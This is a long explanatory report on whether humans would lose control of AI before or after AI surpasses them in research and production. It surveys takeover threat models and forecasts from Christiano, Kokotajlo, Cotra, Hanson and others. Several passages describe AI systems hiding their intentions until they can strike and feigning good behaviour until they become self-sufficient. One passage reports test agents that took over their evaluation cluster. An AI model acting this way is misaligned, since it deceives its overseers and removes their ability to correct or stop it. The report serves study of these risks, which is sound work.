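# Whether humans would lose control of AI before or after it surpasses them economically

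## The two thresholds and why their order matters

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become far more capable than humans disagree about whether humans would lose the ability to stop or redirect AI systems before or after those systems outperform them at research and physical production. If humans lose control first, they may do so while their offices, farms and factories look much as they do today, with most signs of danger inside a few AI companies. If they lose it later, they will have lived through years of visible upheaval, but by then machines may run their power stations and armies.

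Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that changing what counts as "powerful" AI can easily double or triple the forecast wait for someone who expects it within a few years. Loss of control also needs a careful definition, because people could lose control to an attack or simply hand it over.

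### What losing control means

Loss of control is when humans can no longer stop or redirect AI systems that matter to their future, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, defines it similarly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report separates "active" loss, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" loss, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of either.

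By November the tone had changed, at least in some quarters. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the standard methods for training chatbots, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures that month on AI takeover. A takeover is a loss of control that AI systems bring about by pursuing goals of their own and defeating human attempts to stop them. As Christiano describes it, the AIs "call the shots" on Earth in the sense that humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano names Donald Trump among the people who would fail. That detail carries much of the definition, since private citizens cannot stop an army today either; what changes in a takeover is that presidents cannot stop the AIs. Nobody has to die for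 the definition to apply, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would. (If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip.)

Humans can also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could lose control if AI disrupted something they rely on, such as the food supply, even if no machine gained the control they lost. The paper also treats control as a matter of degree that depends on who holds it and over what. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about gradual disempowerment, in which economies, cultures and states, each following its own incentives, drift away from human preferences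 as AI displaces people from them. This process has no obvious date, so it is hard to place in a sequence. Chin and colleagues' definition is broader still, and they hold that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Their definition is useful for diagnosing failures but too broad for deciding which threshold comes first, because some loss of control would then precede everything else almost by definition.

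The last chance to prevent an AI takeover, or a slow drift out of human control, may come before the event itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much. In one of his examples, developers still have a superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, rivals will soon build and release their own version, and there is no time to talk them out of it. The takeover might take years more, but the outcome is already settled.

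In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander instead defines the point of no return as the moment when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Kokotajlo's confined AI has not reached that point, because its developers could still switch it off. The two definitions can therefore give dates years apart for the same course of events. Kokotajlo's definition is the better guide to how much time people have to act, so this report uses it from here on.

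### What outperforming humans means

"Surpassing humans economically" combines two kinds of work. AI research is designing, training and testing better AI systems. AI production is the physical chain that makes and runs them: mines, chip factories, power plants, data centres and the machines that build all of these. Cotra focuses on these two because she expects them to determine the pace of every other sector.

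For any sector, Cotra asks what would happen to output if either the humans or the AIs vanished. Today, every major sector would stop without humans. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply a farmer's yield, but if nobody operated them, everyone would starve. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least some output without humans. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans, and supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner can at best defer to the machine on every move.

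The invented figures below illustrate the thresholds in a sector where humans and AIs work together. Their joint output is set to 100 units in every row, although real output would have grown between rows.

| Stage (invented figures) | Humans and AIs together | AIs alone | Humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 35 |
| Parity | 100 | 26 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 104 | 5 |

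In the adequacy row, removing the humans lowers output by 98 units and removing the AIs lowers it by 65. The losses need not add up to 100, because humans and machines make each other more productive. If *Y* is joint output, *A* is what the AIs could produce alone and *H* is what the humans could produce alone, then adequacy is *A* > 0, parity is *A* > *H*, and supremacy is *A* > *Y*. Since *H* cannot fall below zero, and *Y* is larger than *H* wherever the AIs are any help, a sector must pass the three in that order.

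Parity is a weak condition, since the sector in the table would still lose about three quarters of its output if the people left. Cotra's earlier yardstick for "full automation" of AI research was stricter. It required that progress slow by less than 25 per cent if the leading company dismissed its technical staff, which puts *A* above 75. The sector can also reach parity without any improvement in the AIs if *H* falls, for example because engineers let their skills lapse or can no longer read the code that their AIs have written. *H* also directly affects people's leverage, because it is what they would have left after switching the AIs off.

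The three thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy, each applied to two domains, make six milestones. Writing in 2026, Cotra thought AI research adequacy was very close and would not have been wholly shocked to learn that it had already been reached. The moment would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to AIs as soon as they could barely manage it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year, which puts her guess for research supremacy at around 2031. The last step is short because at parity the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI, compared with thousands now.

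The production milestones come afterwards. Cotra expects the AIs produced by this acceleration to need far less data than current systems to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots. The timing of production adequacy, parity and supremacy would then depend mainly on how fast people could install AI in enough places and build enough machinery for it to operate.

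Evidence from inside Anthropic has since changed Cotra's view of the research side. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, reports METR's best guess that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cotra's response that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

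However, a speed-up measures what AIs add while people are present, not whether AIs would be adequate alone. If METR's central figures are right, and ignoring whatever help AI was already giving a year before, removing the AIs would reduce Anthropic's present pace by roughly 40 per cent. Research parity would require that removing the staff reduce it by less than that, and nothing published suggests that it would. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the success rate of its agents, working alone, at 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the March figure. The rate varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing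 the code that serves finished models. Research done entirely by such agents could stall at whichever step they do worst.

### What AI could do and what it does

Each of these milestones can have two dates, one for when AI could do the work and one for when people actually use it to do that work. Tom Davidson drew this distinction in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, separating how fast AI capabilities rise from how fast their effects on the world grow. Regulation or scarce equipment could delay the effects for decades after the capabilities exist. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy, so growth figures show no warning before a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) suddenly disempowers humanity.

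Adoption is uneven so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites US figures in which reported use of AI ranges from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives even odds that this gap will last less than ten years. He also gives even odds that, within four years of the same starting point, AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields. If those medians are roughly right, superhuman AI will arrive while ordinary firms are still adopting human-level AI.

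Cotra expects a much shorter lag, but she is describing only the AI industry. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and already automating itself as fast as it can. Both estimates could be right, since the AI supply chain might automate itself while hospitals and building sites lag far behind. Statistics for the whole economy would then be a poor guide to when either threshold is crossed.

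### Self-sufficient AI

A further milestone, self-sufficiency, depends on both capability and deployment. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Its robots would have to keep the power on and maintain the buildings. To grow, it would eventually have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. AI systems might have the skills to do all this and still not be self-sufficient, because people had chosen to keep maintaining the power plants themselves.

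Self-sufficiency is slightly beyond production adequacy. Suppose 10 of every 100 chips wear out each year, and machines working without human help can replace only four of them. Production would be adequate by Cotra's definition, but the AI population would shrink. Production supremacy is, in her words, "well past" the point where AIs are barely self-sufficient.

The milestone matters because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would be destroying itself. Power plants would stop and data centres would go dark, which Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* (2026), gives as the main reason to doubt that an AI would release a lethal pathogen at the first opportunity. An AI indifferent to its own survival would be an exception, though Alexander considers such goals unlikely. Ruling people is less demanding than replacing them. Cotra's essay in Planned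 Obsolescence allows that AIs might take over the world and hold it securely while still depending on humans for key physical tasks, which they could obtain by manipulation or coercion. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. (Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency more likely than not within ten years; Lee's median is fifty.)

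### The possible orders

Humans might lose control at several points in this sequence. If they lost it later, they would probably have had more warning but been less able to act on it.

Humans could lose control as early as the period when companies are still automating AI research. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI at an accelerating rate, would quite likely pass a point where developers could no longer control what they were producing. Cotra's dates put about three years between research adequacy and research supremacy, and an explosion could shorten that. Most of the warning would come from inside the laboratories, as research speed-ups and misbehaviour in tests, because economic signs lag behind capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls it realistic, although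 unlikely, that humanity passes the full point of no return during 2027. Humans would still have considerable leverage, since any rebellious system would depend on power plants and chip factories staffed by people. But few people would know they needed to react, and they would have little time to do so.

If control survives until research supremacy but fails before production supremacy, the public will have seen more by then, including AI systems that no human researcher can improve on, robots arriving in factories, and perhaps large numbers of people out of work. Alexander's medians suggest that this period could last for years. Human leverage would shrink site by site as mines, ports and power plants stopped needing crews. At some point in this period, AI would become self-sufficient. Until then, a misaligned AI would need living humans, willing or not. If it planned ahead, it would have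 a reason to behave well in the meantime, and its good behaviour would deprive people of a warning shot, an incident that shows the danger clearly while there is still time to respond.

If humans lost control only after production supremacy, they would have the longest warning. But the warning would be that AI was transforming the economy, which Davidson rightly lists separately from clear evidence that AI is dangerous. A decade of abundance from well-behaved machines might reassure people. They would also have almost no leverage by then. Cotra expects every country to rely wholly on an automated military at that stage, and thinks AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. A president could still stop the AIs, but only as long as they obeyed. The last chance to keep control might also have passed long before control was lost. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, weak and narrow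 AIs spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow development or to keep AIs out of positions of power.

Humans might also never lose control. AI systems might stay reliably obedient however capable they became, governments might halt development in time, or AI might fall short of what its developers expect. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect developers to keep control of superintelligent AI and the first country or company to build it to overpower everyone else. In that future somebody stays in control, but most of humanity does not. The paper also describes a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over some or most human tasks without ending states or economies, and people go on participating, if only as owners of capital and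 consumers. Whether those people keep control is harder to judge. They do if they can still redirect the machines that support them, but if they only collect the income, they may have lost control without any event that marks when.

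## The view that the economy changes first, with humans still in charge

Some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy in plain sight for years before any AI system could overpower humanity. In their picture people would watch output climb, would see AI systems misbehave while those systems were still weak enough to correct, and would have time to pass laws. Christiano wrote the best-known version in 2018, eight years before his lectures on AI takeover, in an essay called *Takeoff speeds*. ("Takeoff" is the field's word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.)

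### Growth before superintelligence

Christiano argues that technologies usually improve gradually, so before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly less powerful. It will already be worth a great deal of money, so companies will buy it and output will grow faster. He guessed that AI able to push world growth to around 50 per cent a year would come before AI able to push it to 100 per cent, with a gap of years rather than months or decades. Whoever built the stronger system would be doing so in a world that was already changing fast and already had other powerful AI.

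Christiano turned this into a testable prediction, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*: world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling. If the prediction holds, takeoff is "slow", though only by the standards of this debate.

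At a constant growth rate *g*, output doubles in *T* years when (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2. Doubling in four years therefore requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The milder version, with doublings in eight years and two years, requires about 9 and 41 per cent. World output has recently grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even the four-year doubling in Christiano's prediction means growth about six times as fast as today's.

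A takeoff can count as slow yet give less warning than "four years" suggests, because growth need not be constant. Suppose growth ran at 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in successive years and then hit 100 per cent. Output would have slightly more than doubled over the first four years, so the takeoff would count as slow. But output would have risen by only 16 per cent in the first two years, and the year of 20 per cent growth would end only twelve months before the one-year doubling began.

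Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Christiano seems to have become less sure of a slow takeoff later. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the objection that AI could improve steadily but barely affect world output until it was close to transformative, because it starts as such a small part of the economy. A reply evidently written by Christiano increases the chance of failing the test from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, with most of the failures close to the boundary.

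The reply includes a simple model of where the boundary lies. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and fixes human output at 1. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output would have risen from 1/81 to 1 and the total from about 1.01 to 2. This is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and growth over the previous four years would have looked almost normal.

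Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year at the time. He still leaned towards a slow takeoff because humans and AIs make each other more productive, so the gains come earlier, and because AI research needs computers and experiments as well as labour. But he said that most AI systems might work on improving AI, while only a tiny minority of humans do, so AI progress could speed up while AI's total output was still small compared with humanity's.

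Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI takeover, disputes the assumption that technology that is almost as good will have effects that are almost as large. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the essay, his main forecast is that growth stays near 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly dies. He points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He adds that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of its intentions from its operators would wait to strike until it could hide all of them, so a small gain in ability could produce a huge change in behaviour. Regulation, as in Davidson's extreme case, could further widen the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects.

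The chimpanzee case shows that large jumps are possible. It is weaker evidence that companies will make one, because AI companies are trying to build things of commercial value and evolution did not select for that. Still, Yudkowsky points out that Christiano's test depends on the economy absorbing each generation of AI before the next one arrives.

### Small innovations, widely spread

The economist Robin Hanson had by then been arguing against Yudkowsky for about a decade that change would be gradual, mostly from the history of innovation. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he frames the dispute as one about "lumpiness", or whether progress comes in a few large advances or many small ones. Studies of research and invention usually find most of the value in the small ones, and Hanson thinks the same is true of computer science. The blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* adds that improvements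 have come from many industries and places, and that sharing has let most of the world gain from even the biggest inventions.

If AI progress follows this pattern, no single team can get far ahead of the others. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but across the whole world rather than in one system that outgrows its rivals. He grants that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were exceptions to the pattern.

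Hanson has also said what would change his mind. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better for it, as proof that AI can leap. Hanson replied that one large leap, like one large earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed looking at citations, because a few papers should receive an unusually large share of them if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy. He acknowledged in a postscript that researchers might cite papers according to their rank within a field rather than the size of the advance, though he thought this unlikely. Every field would then show the same pattern, however lumpy its progress.

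A candidate for a second leap came in October 2026. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano told an audience AI had brought about more progress in mathematics that month than the previous decade had seen. That is a very large lump, but it does not settle the matter against Hanson, because the leap was in what AI achieved in one field, and the AI itself may have improved in small steps. Still, it shows that small steps in a technology can lead to abrupt results for the people who work alongside it.

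A reader of Overcoming Bias made a more basic objection, that AI can help to improve AI, so one small advance could snowball into the largest lump in history. The same reader admitted that the known cases of such feedback had all been weak. Hanson partly concedes the point in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* on Overcoming Bias. He writes that individual innovations add up to a smooth curve, but the rate of innovation has jumped at least four times, each time because people found a much better way to try out and spread new ideas. History is therefore good evidence that progress is steady within an era, but a much poorer guide to when an era will end. If AI sets off a fifth jump, the world could have little time to adjust even if Hanson is right that no single project wins.

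### Intelligence as one input among many

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a newer economic argument in 2025, after leaving the forecasting group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They told Patel that they expected explosive economic growth but thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was misleading. Besiroglu compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines multiplied physical power, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at the same time, and growth depended on the combination.

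On this view, a highly intelligent AI in a data centre cannot do much alone. It needs chips, data, experimental results, and physical capital such as factories and machines, all of which take time to build up. Automation therefore spreads through the whole economy, as progress in one sector provides what the others need.

They used trends in compute (processing power) to reason about timing. Over roughly ten years, developers had increased the compute used to train the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Besiroglu counted about one major new ability for every three orders: first complex games, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning. He estimated that three or four more orders were possible before AI infrastructure would take up a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, that would produce about one more major ability, but he could think of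 several that AI still lacked, including acting independently over long periods. Erdil guessed that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed about five years sooner.

They also thought other people underrated how much a job involves. Travel agents book flights, but they spend most of their time on other things, so an AI that books flights does not replace them. But Erdil also rejected the slowest forecasts. He said Hanson likes to extrapolate from the small share of the economy that AI had automated so far, a method that would put full automation centuries away.

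Patel objected mainly that recent abilities had needed little extra computing. Turning a large language model into a chatbot took around 1 per cent more, and teaching it to reason seemed to take about as little, so the ability to act independently might be just as close. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight, because a researcher in 2015 would have had none of the models, data or hardware on which the last step depended. Both points could be true. An ability might take a decade of groundwork and then arrive within months, leaving the economy little time to adapt.

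The pair are optimistic about how people will fare for the same economic reasons. Patel introduces them as thinking that the whole "alignment" framing, in which everything depends on whether developers give AI the right goals, is wrong. If growth depends on many inputs at once, AI systems would become powerful inside an economy of existing companies, property and laws, and they would need resources that people own. An AI that turned against its human partners would risk losing those resources. People would meanwhile become much richer from their land and investments, even as their wages mattered less. This is a reasonable explanation of why humans could fare acceptably during the transition, but it is less convincing about what happens afterwards, since AI would depend on people only until it became self-sufficient.

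By November 2026 Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, had partly changed his view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Kokotajlo and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He still doubted that AI could improve itself very far on a fixed stock of chips, though he gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years. The two agreed that civilisation needs a sensible plan, whichever man's odds are right. Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected.

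In 2025 Besiroglu said he would change his views substantially if an AI could download a newly released video game, with no guides to learn from, and play it to the end. In his forecasts for 2027, Erdil now expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop. Besiroglu also wanted to see similar skill well beyond games, so the forecast does not fully match his test, but evidence that the pair once treated as a reason to doubt long timelines may soon appear.

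The argument about human welfare has also shifted. Another important disagreement Patel lists is over how well AIs would treat people once AIs were far more numerous and intelligent, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. In 2025 the case that people would be safe could rest on AIs needing human partners. The newer question is whether AIs would be kind without that need, and economics is much less useful for answering it.

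### Decades of diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the slowest change of all. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while remaining under human control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, rules and working arrangements. Better models do little to speed that up. They think people will stay in control because people decide what each system may do and can audit it, restrict its access and switch it off. They expect such supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

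Powerful machines might raise output slowly because most products require many different tasks, and the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. This is a standard argument in economics. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) calls it the problem of "weak links" in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his journal article on AI and the economic future. Jones, who has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, describes two scenarios for the next 25 to 30 years. He uses Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase for the milder one. In the other, AI greatly accelerates growth. He thinks both are possible and that the truth probably lies between them.

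A toy version of the idea, much cruder than Jones's own model, shows how weak links affect output over time. Suppose every product needs a fixed amount of each task, machines do their tasks for free, and the workers they replace move to the remaining tasks. If machines do a share *s* of all tasks, output is 1/(1 − *s*) times its starting level. Suppose also that AI takes over another 2 per cent of the original tasks every year and that there is no other source of growth.

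| Years since the start (invented figures) | Tasks done by machines | Output (start = 1) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 80% | 5 | 11% |
| 45 | 90% | 10 | 25% |
| 48 | 96% | 25 | 100% |

Growth figures would look ordinary for the first 25 years, although machines would have taken over half of all tasks by then. The explosion comes from automating the last few weak links. Output triples between years 44 and 48, so this economy easily passes Christiano's test. Someone could reasonably call AI a normal technology in year 20 but not in year 47, even though the pace of automation never changes. Jones's own estimate is far lower than the figures at the bottom of the table. US output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth might exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually removed nearly all the weak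 links.

Slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives little protection against a failure of control inside an AI company, and one has already happened on a small scale. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe how AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a real takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Those exceptions are large, but the incident did not depend on how many businesses had adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples, such as the electric motor, include nothing like it.

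### Whether visible change keeps humans in charge

In all four accounts, AI visibly changes the world over a long period in which no single system can seize control of it. Mistakes in that period would be survivable, so companies, courts and governments could learn from them. The accounts differ widely on how much would change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like the spread of electricity. Hanson expects an upheaval once machines can do nearly all human work. Christiano, in his essay, and the Mechanize founders expect growth faster than any country has ever sustained.

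The two views also depend on different assumptions about how quickly AI is adopted. In Christiano's view, economic growth gives warning of more dangerous systems, but only if businesses put each new generation of AI to work quickly. Otherwise the growth does not appear before those systems do. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption for safety. If the world adopts AI as slowly as they expect while laboratories improve it as fast as the laboratories' leaders hope, the economy would not change first.

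Recent forecasts point towards rapid AI progress without double-digit economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. Yet they call growth above 10 per cent in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 per cent, and at 4.5 per cent an economy takes almost 16 years to double. Noahpinion's *Roundup #80* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists, AI experts, skilled amateur forecasters and the public broadly agreed about AI's abilities in 2030. Their middle scenario had AI writing high-quality novels and completing coding tasks that take a person five days. Only the AI experts expected growth to pick up much, and their most optimistic scenario was 5.3 per cent. Some economists in the survey pointed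 out that earlier general-purpose technologies had taken decades to raise productivity.

If these forecasters are right, growth could stay within the range of an ordinary boom while AI becomes superhuman in one field after another. People would have other signs to go by, such as AI's results in mathematics, but the doubling test would be close to useless as an alarm. (Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by GDP in the first place.)

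Visible growth would not guarantee human control either, and Christiano never thought it would. Overcoming Bias quotes his later worry that humans could gradually lose control to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or the number of complaints to the police.

Hanson's reply draws on the economics of agents, people hired to act on someone else's behalf. Agents keep some of the gains for themselves, but economists have not found that cleverer agents are worse for those who hire them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king, who would probably do better with able ministers than with foolish ones.

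The comparison is reassuring only while someone can still keep the ministers in check. Hanson says that agents cause more trouble when they can hide what they know and do, and when they can easily coordinate. Thousands of copies of one AI model, working faster than people can follow, might be able to do both. Hanson also accepts that AIs more useful than humans could save their earnings and come to control most of the world's capital, so in his version of the future, humans grow richer but don't necessarily remain in charge.

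Christiano's forecasts have changed the most. In 2023 he told Patel that he typically pictured a future in which AIs ran companies and fought wars on people's behalf, while he put his savings in an index fund. He hoped that humanity could build the technology without also having to decide then whether to hand over to a new species. He gave very powerful AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and that the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

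Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano now describes much the same world he might have described a decade earlier, except for the timing. The doubling test depends almost entirely on timing. If superintelligence arrived within a year and doubled world output soon afterwards, the test would fail, because output has grown by only about an eighth over the past four years.

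## The view that control is lost first, while AI research is being automated

Two years after Christiano proposed the doubling test, Kokotajlo (2020) criticized it in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, which is only loosely connected to world output and could come years before growth speeds up. Yudkowsky put a similar argument to Christiano in 2021. By the autumn of 2026, Christiano himself was warning that AI systems might be able to overpower humanity within a year, which would leave the economy almost no time to change first.

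Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky's case for control being lost first relies mostly on the economy responding slowly to AI, while Christiano's relies on AI research speeding up enormously. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

### Kokotajlo's case against watching growth

Kokotajlo argues that faster economic growth would result from better AI, since he sees little chance that space mining, fusion power or 3D printing would speed up the world economy within twenty years. An AI-caused point of no return would also result from better AI. Both would therefore require AI to have certain abilities, and then some time for those abilities to take effect.

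Suppose the abilities that would speed up growth appear in year *G* and take *g* years to show in growth figures, while the abilities that would cause a point of no return appear in year *P* and take *p* years to cause it (the notation is not Kokotajlo's). The point of no return comes first if *P* + *p* is smaller than *G* + *g*. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to arrive together, who has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar. He sets no exact threshold for faster growth, only that it be "noticeably faster than usual", and the usual rate is about 3 per cent a year.

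Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect *g* to be long. To speed up the whole world economy, companies would have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms that have already paid their fixed costs. Wars can be quicker (Cortés conquered Mexico in two years), and Kokotajlo suspects that politics moves even faster.

New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, which cannot replace ordinary workers until they cost less than those workers do. But one very capable AI could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost $1 million a day to run, which many governments and large companies could afford.

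Kokotajlo argues that a misaligned AI would win if it neutralised the people trying to stop it, because time would then be on its side, so it might not need to seize anything. If the safety method used to train it had failed, it would only have to persuade those in power that the method had worked, and many respected people would already be saying so. In 2020 he described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. It is larger now, and includes a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Still, Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Hinton asked governments and large technology companies to stop denying the threat, so it may not be hard for an AI to persuade them to ignore it.

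Some of Kokotajlo's other routes involve no scheming AI at all:

- A company or government project that dismisses the risks could use fairly weak AI to win the argument about them.
- AI persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer solve the safety problem together.
- Rival superpowers could keep their best AI research to themselves, so that growth stayed low because nobody could buy the technology.
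- Someone could cause a catastrophe outright. Kokotajlo counts dozens of actors already capable of that, and none capable of accelerating world growth.

He also describes a "sonic boom" in research, in which AI tools improve so fast that by the time one generation has pushed growth above 3 per cent, laboratories have built several better ones. At least one of those could cause a point of no return very quickly. This route is closest to what Christiano now fears.

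Kokotajlo argues that because there are so many routes to losing control, at least one is more likely to come before growth. The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion, because AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic.

### Objections, and what Kokotajlo would measure instead

In the version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo answers that objection. He supposes that growth would speed up noticeably once AI had automated about 30 per cent of the tasks people do. It does not seem crazy to him that AI would by then be able to do enough to cause at least one point of no return.

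The reply is stronger than it first appears, because growth depends on how fast tasks are automated, not on the share already automated. In the previous section's toy economy, where machines take over another 2 per cent of tasks each year, they do 30 per cent by year 15 and growth is still slightly under 3 per cent. If they took over the same 30 per cent in two years, output would grow by about 20 per cent a year, and the change would be obvious. So we can conclude little from the 30 per cent figure without knowing when that share is reached.

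Another objection is that large commercial uses of AI should at least come before the point of no return, so people could watch the market value of AI companies instead of GDP. Kokotajlo agrees that this would be a significantly better measure. Market value can also mislead, though. In the November interview, Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if, as METR had found, progress had doubled. Investors look beyond current revenue, but they have to guess how much of a laboratory's progress will become a product.

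The most serious objection came from Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, according to Kokotajlo's later review of his own post. He thought AI products would have dramatically shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation, and the economy would speed up, in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. In the notation above, Christiano thinks *g* is short. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind.

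Christiano also objected to Kokotajlo's main historical example, the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its trend since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks the people of other continents had passed something like a point of no return by 1700, because by then they could do little to affect who would dominate the world.

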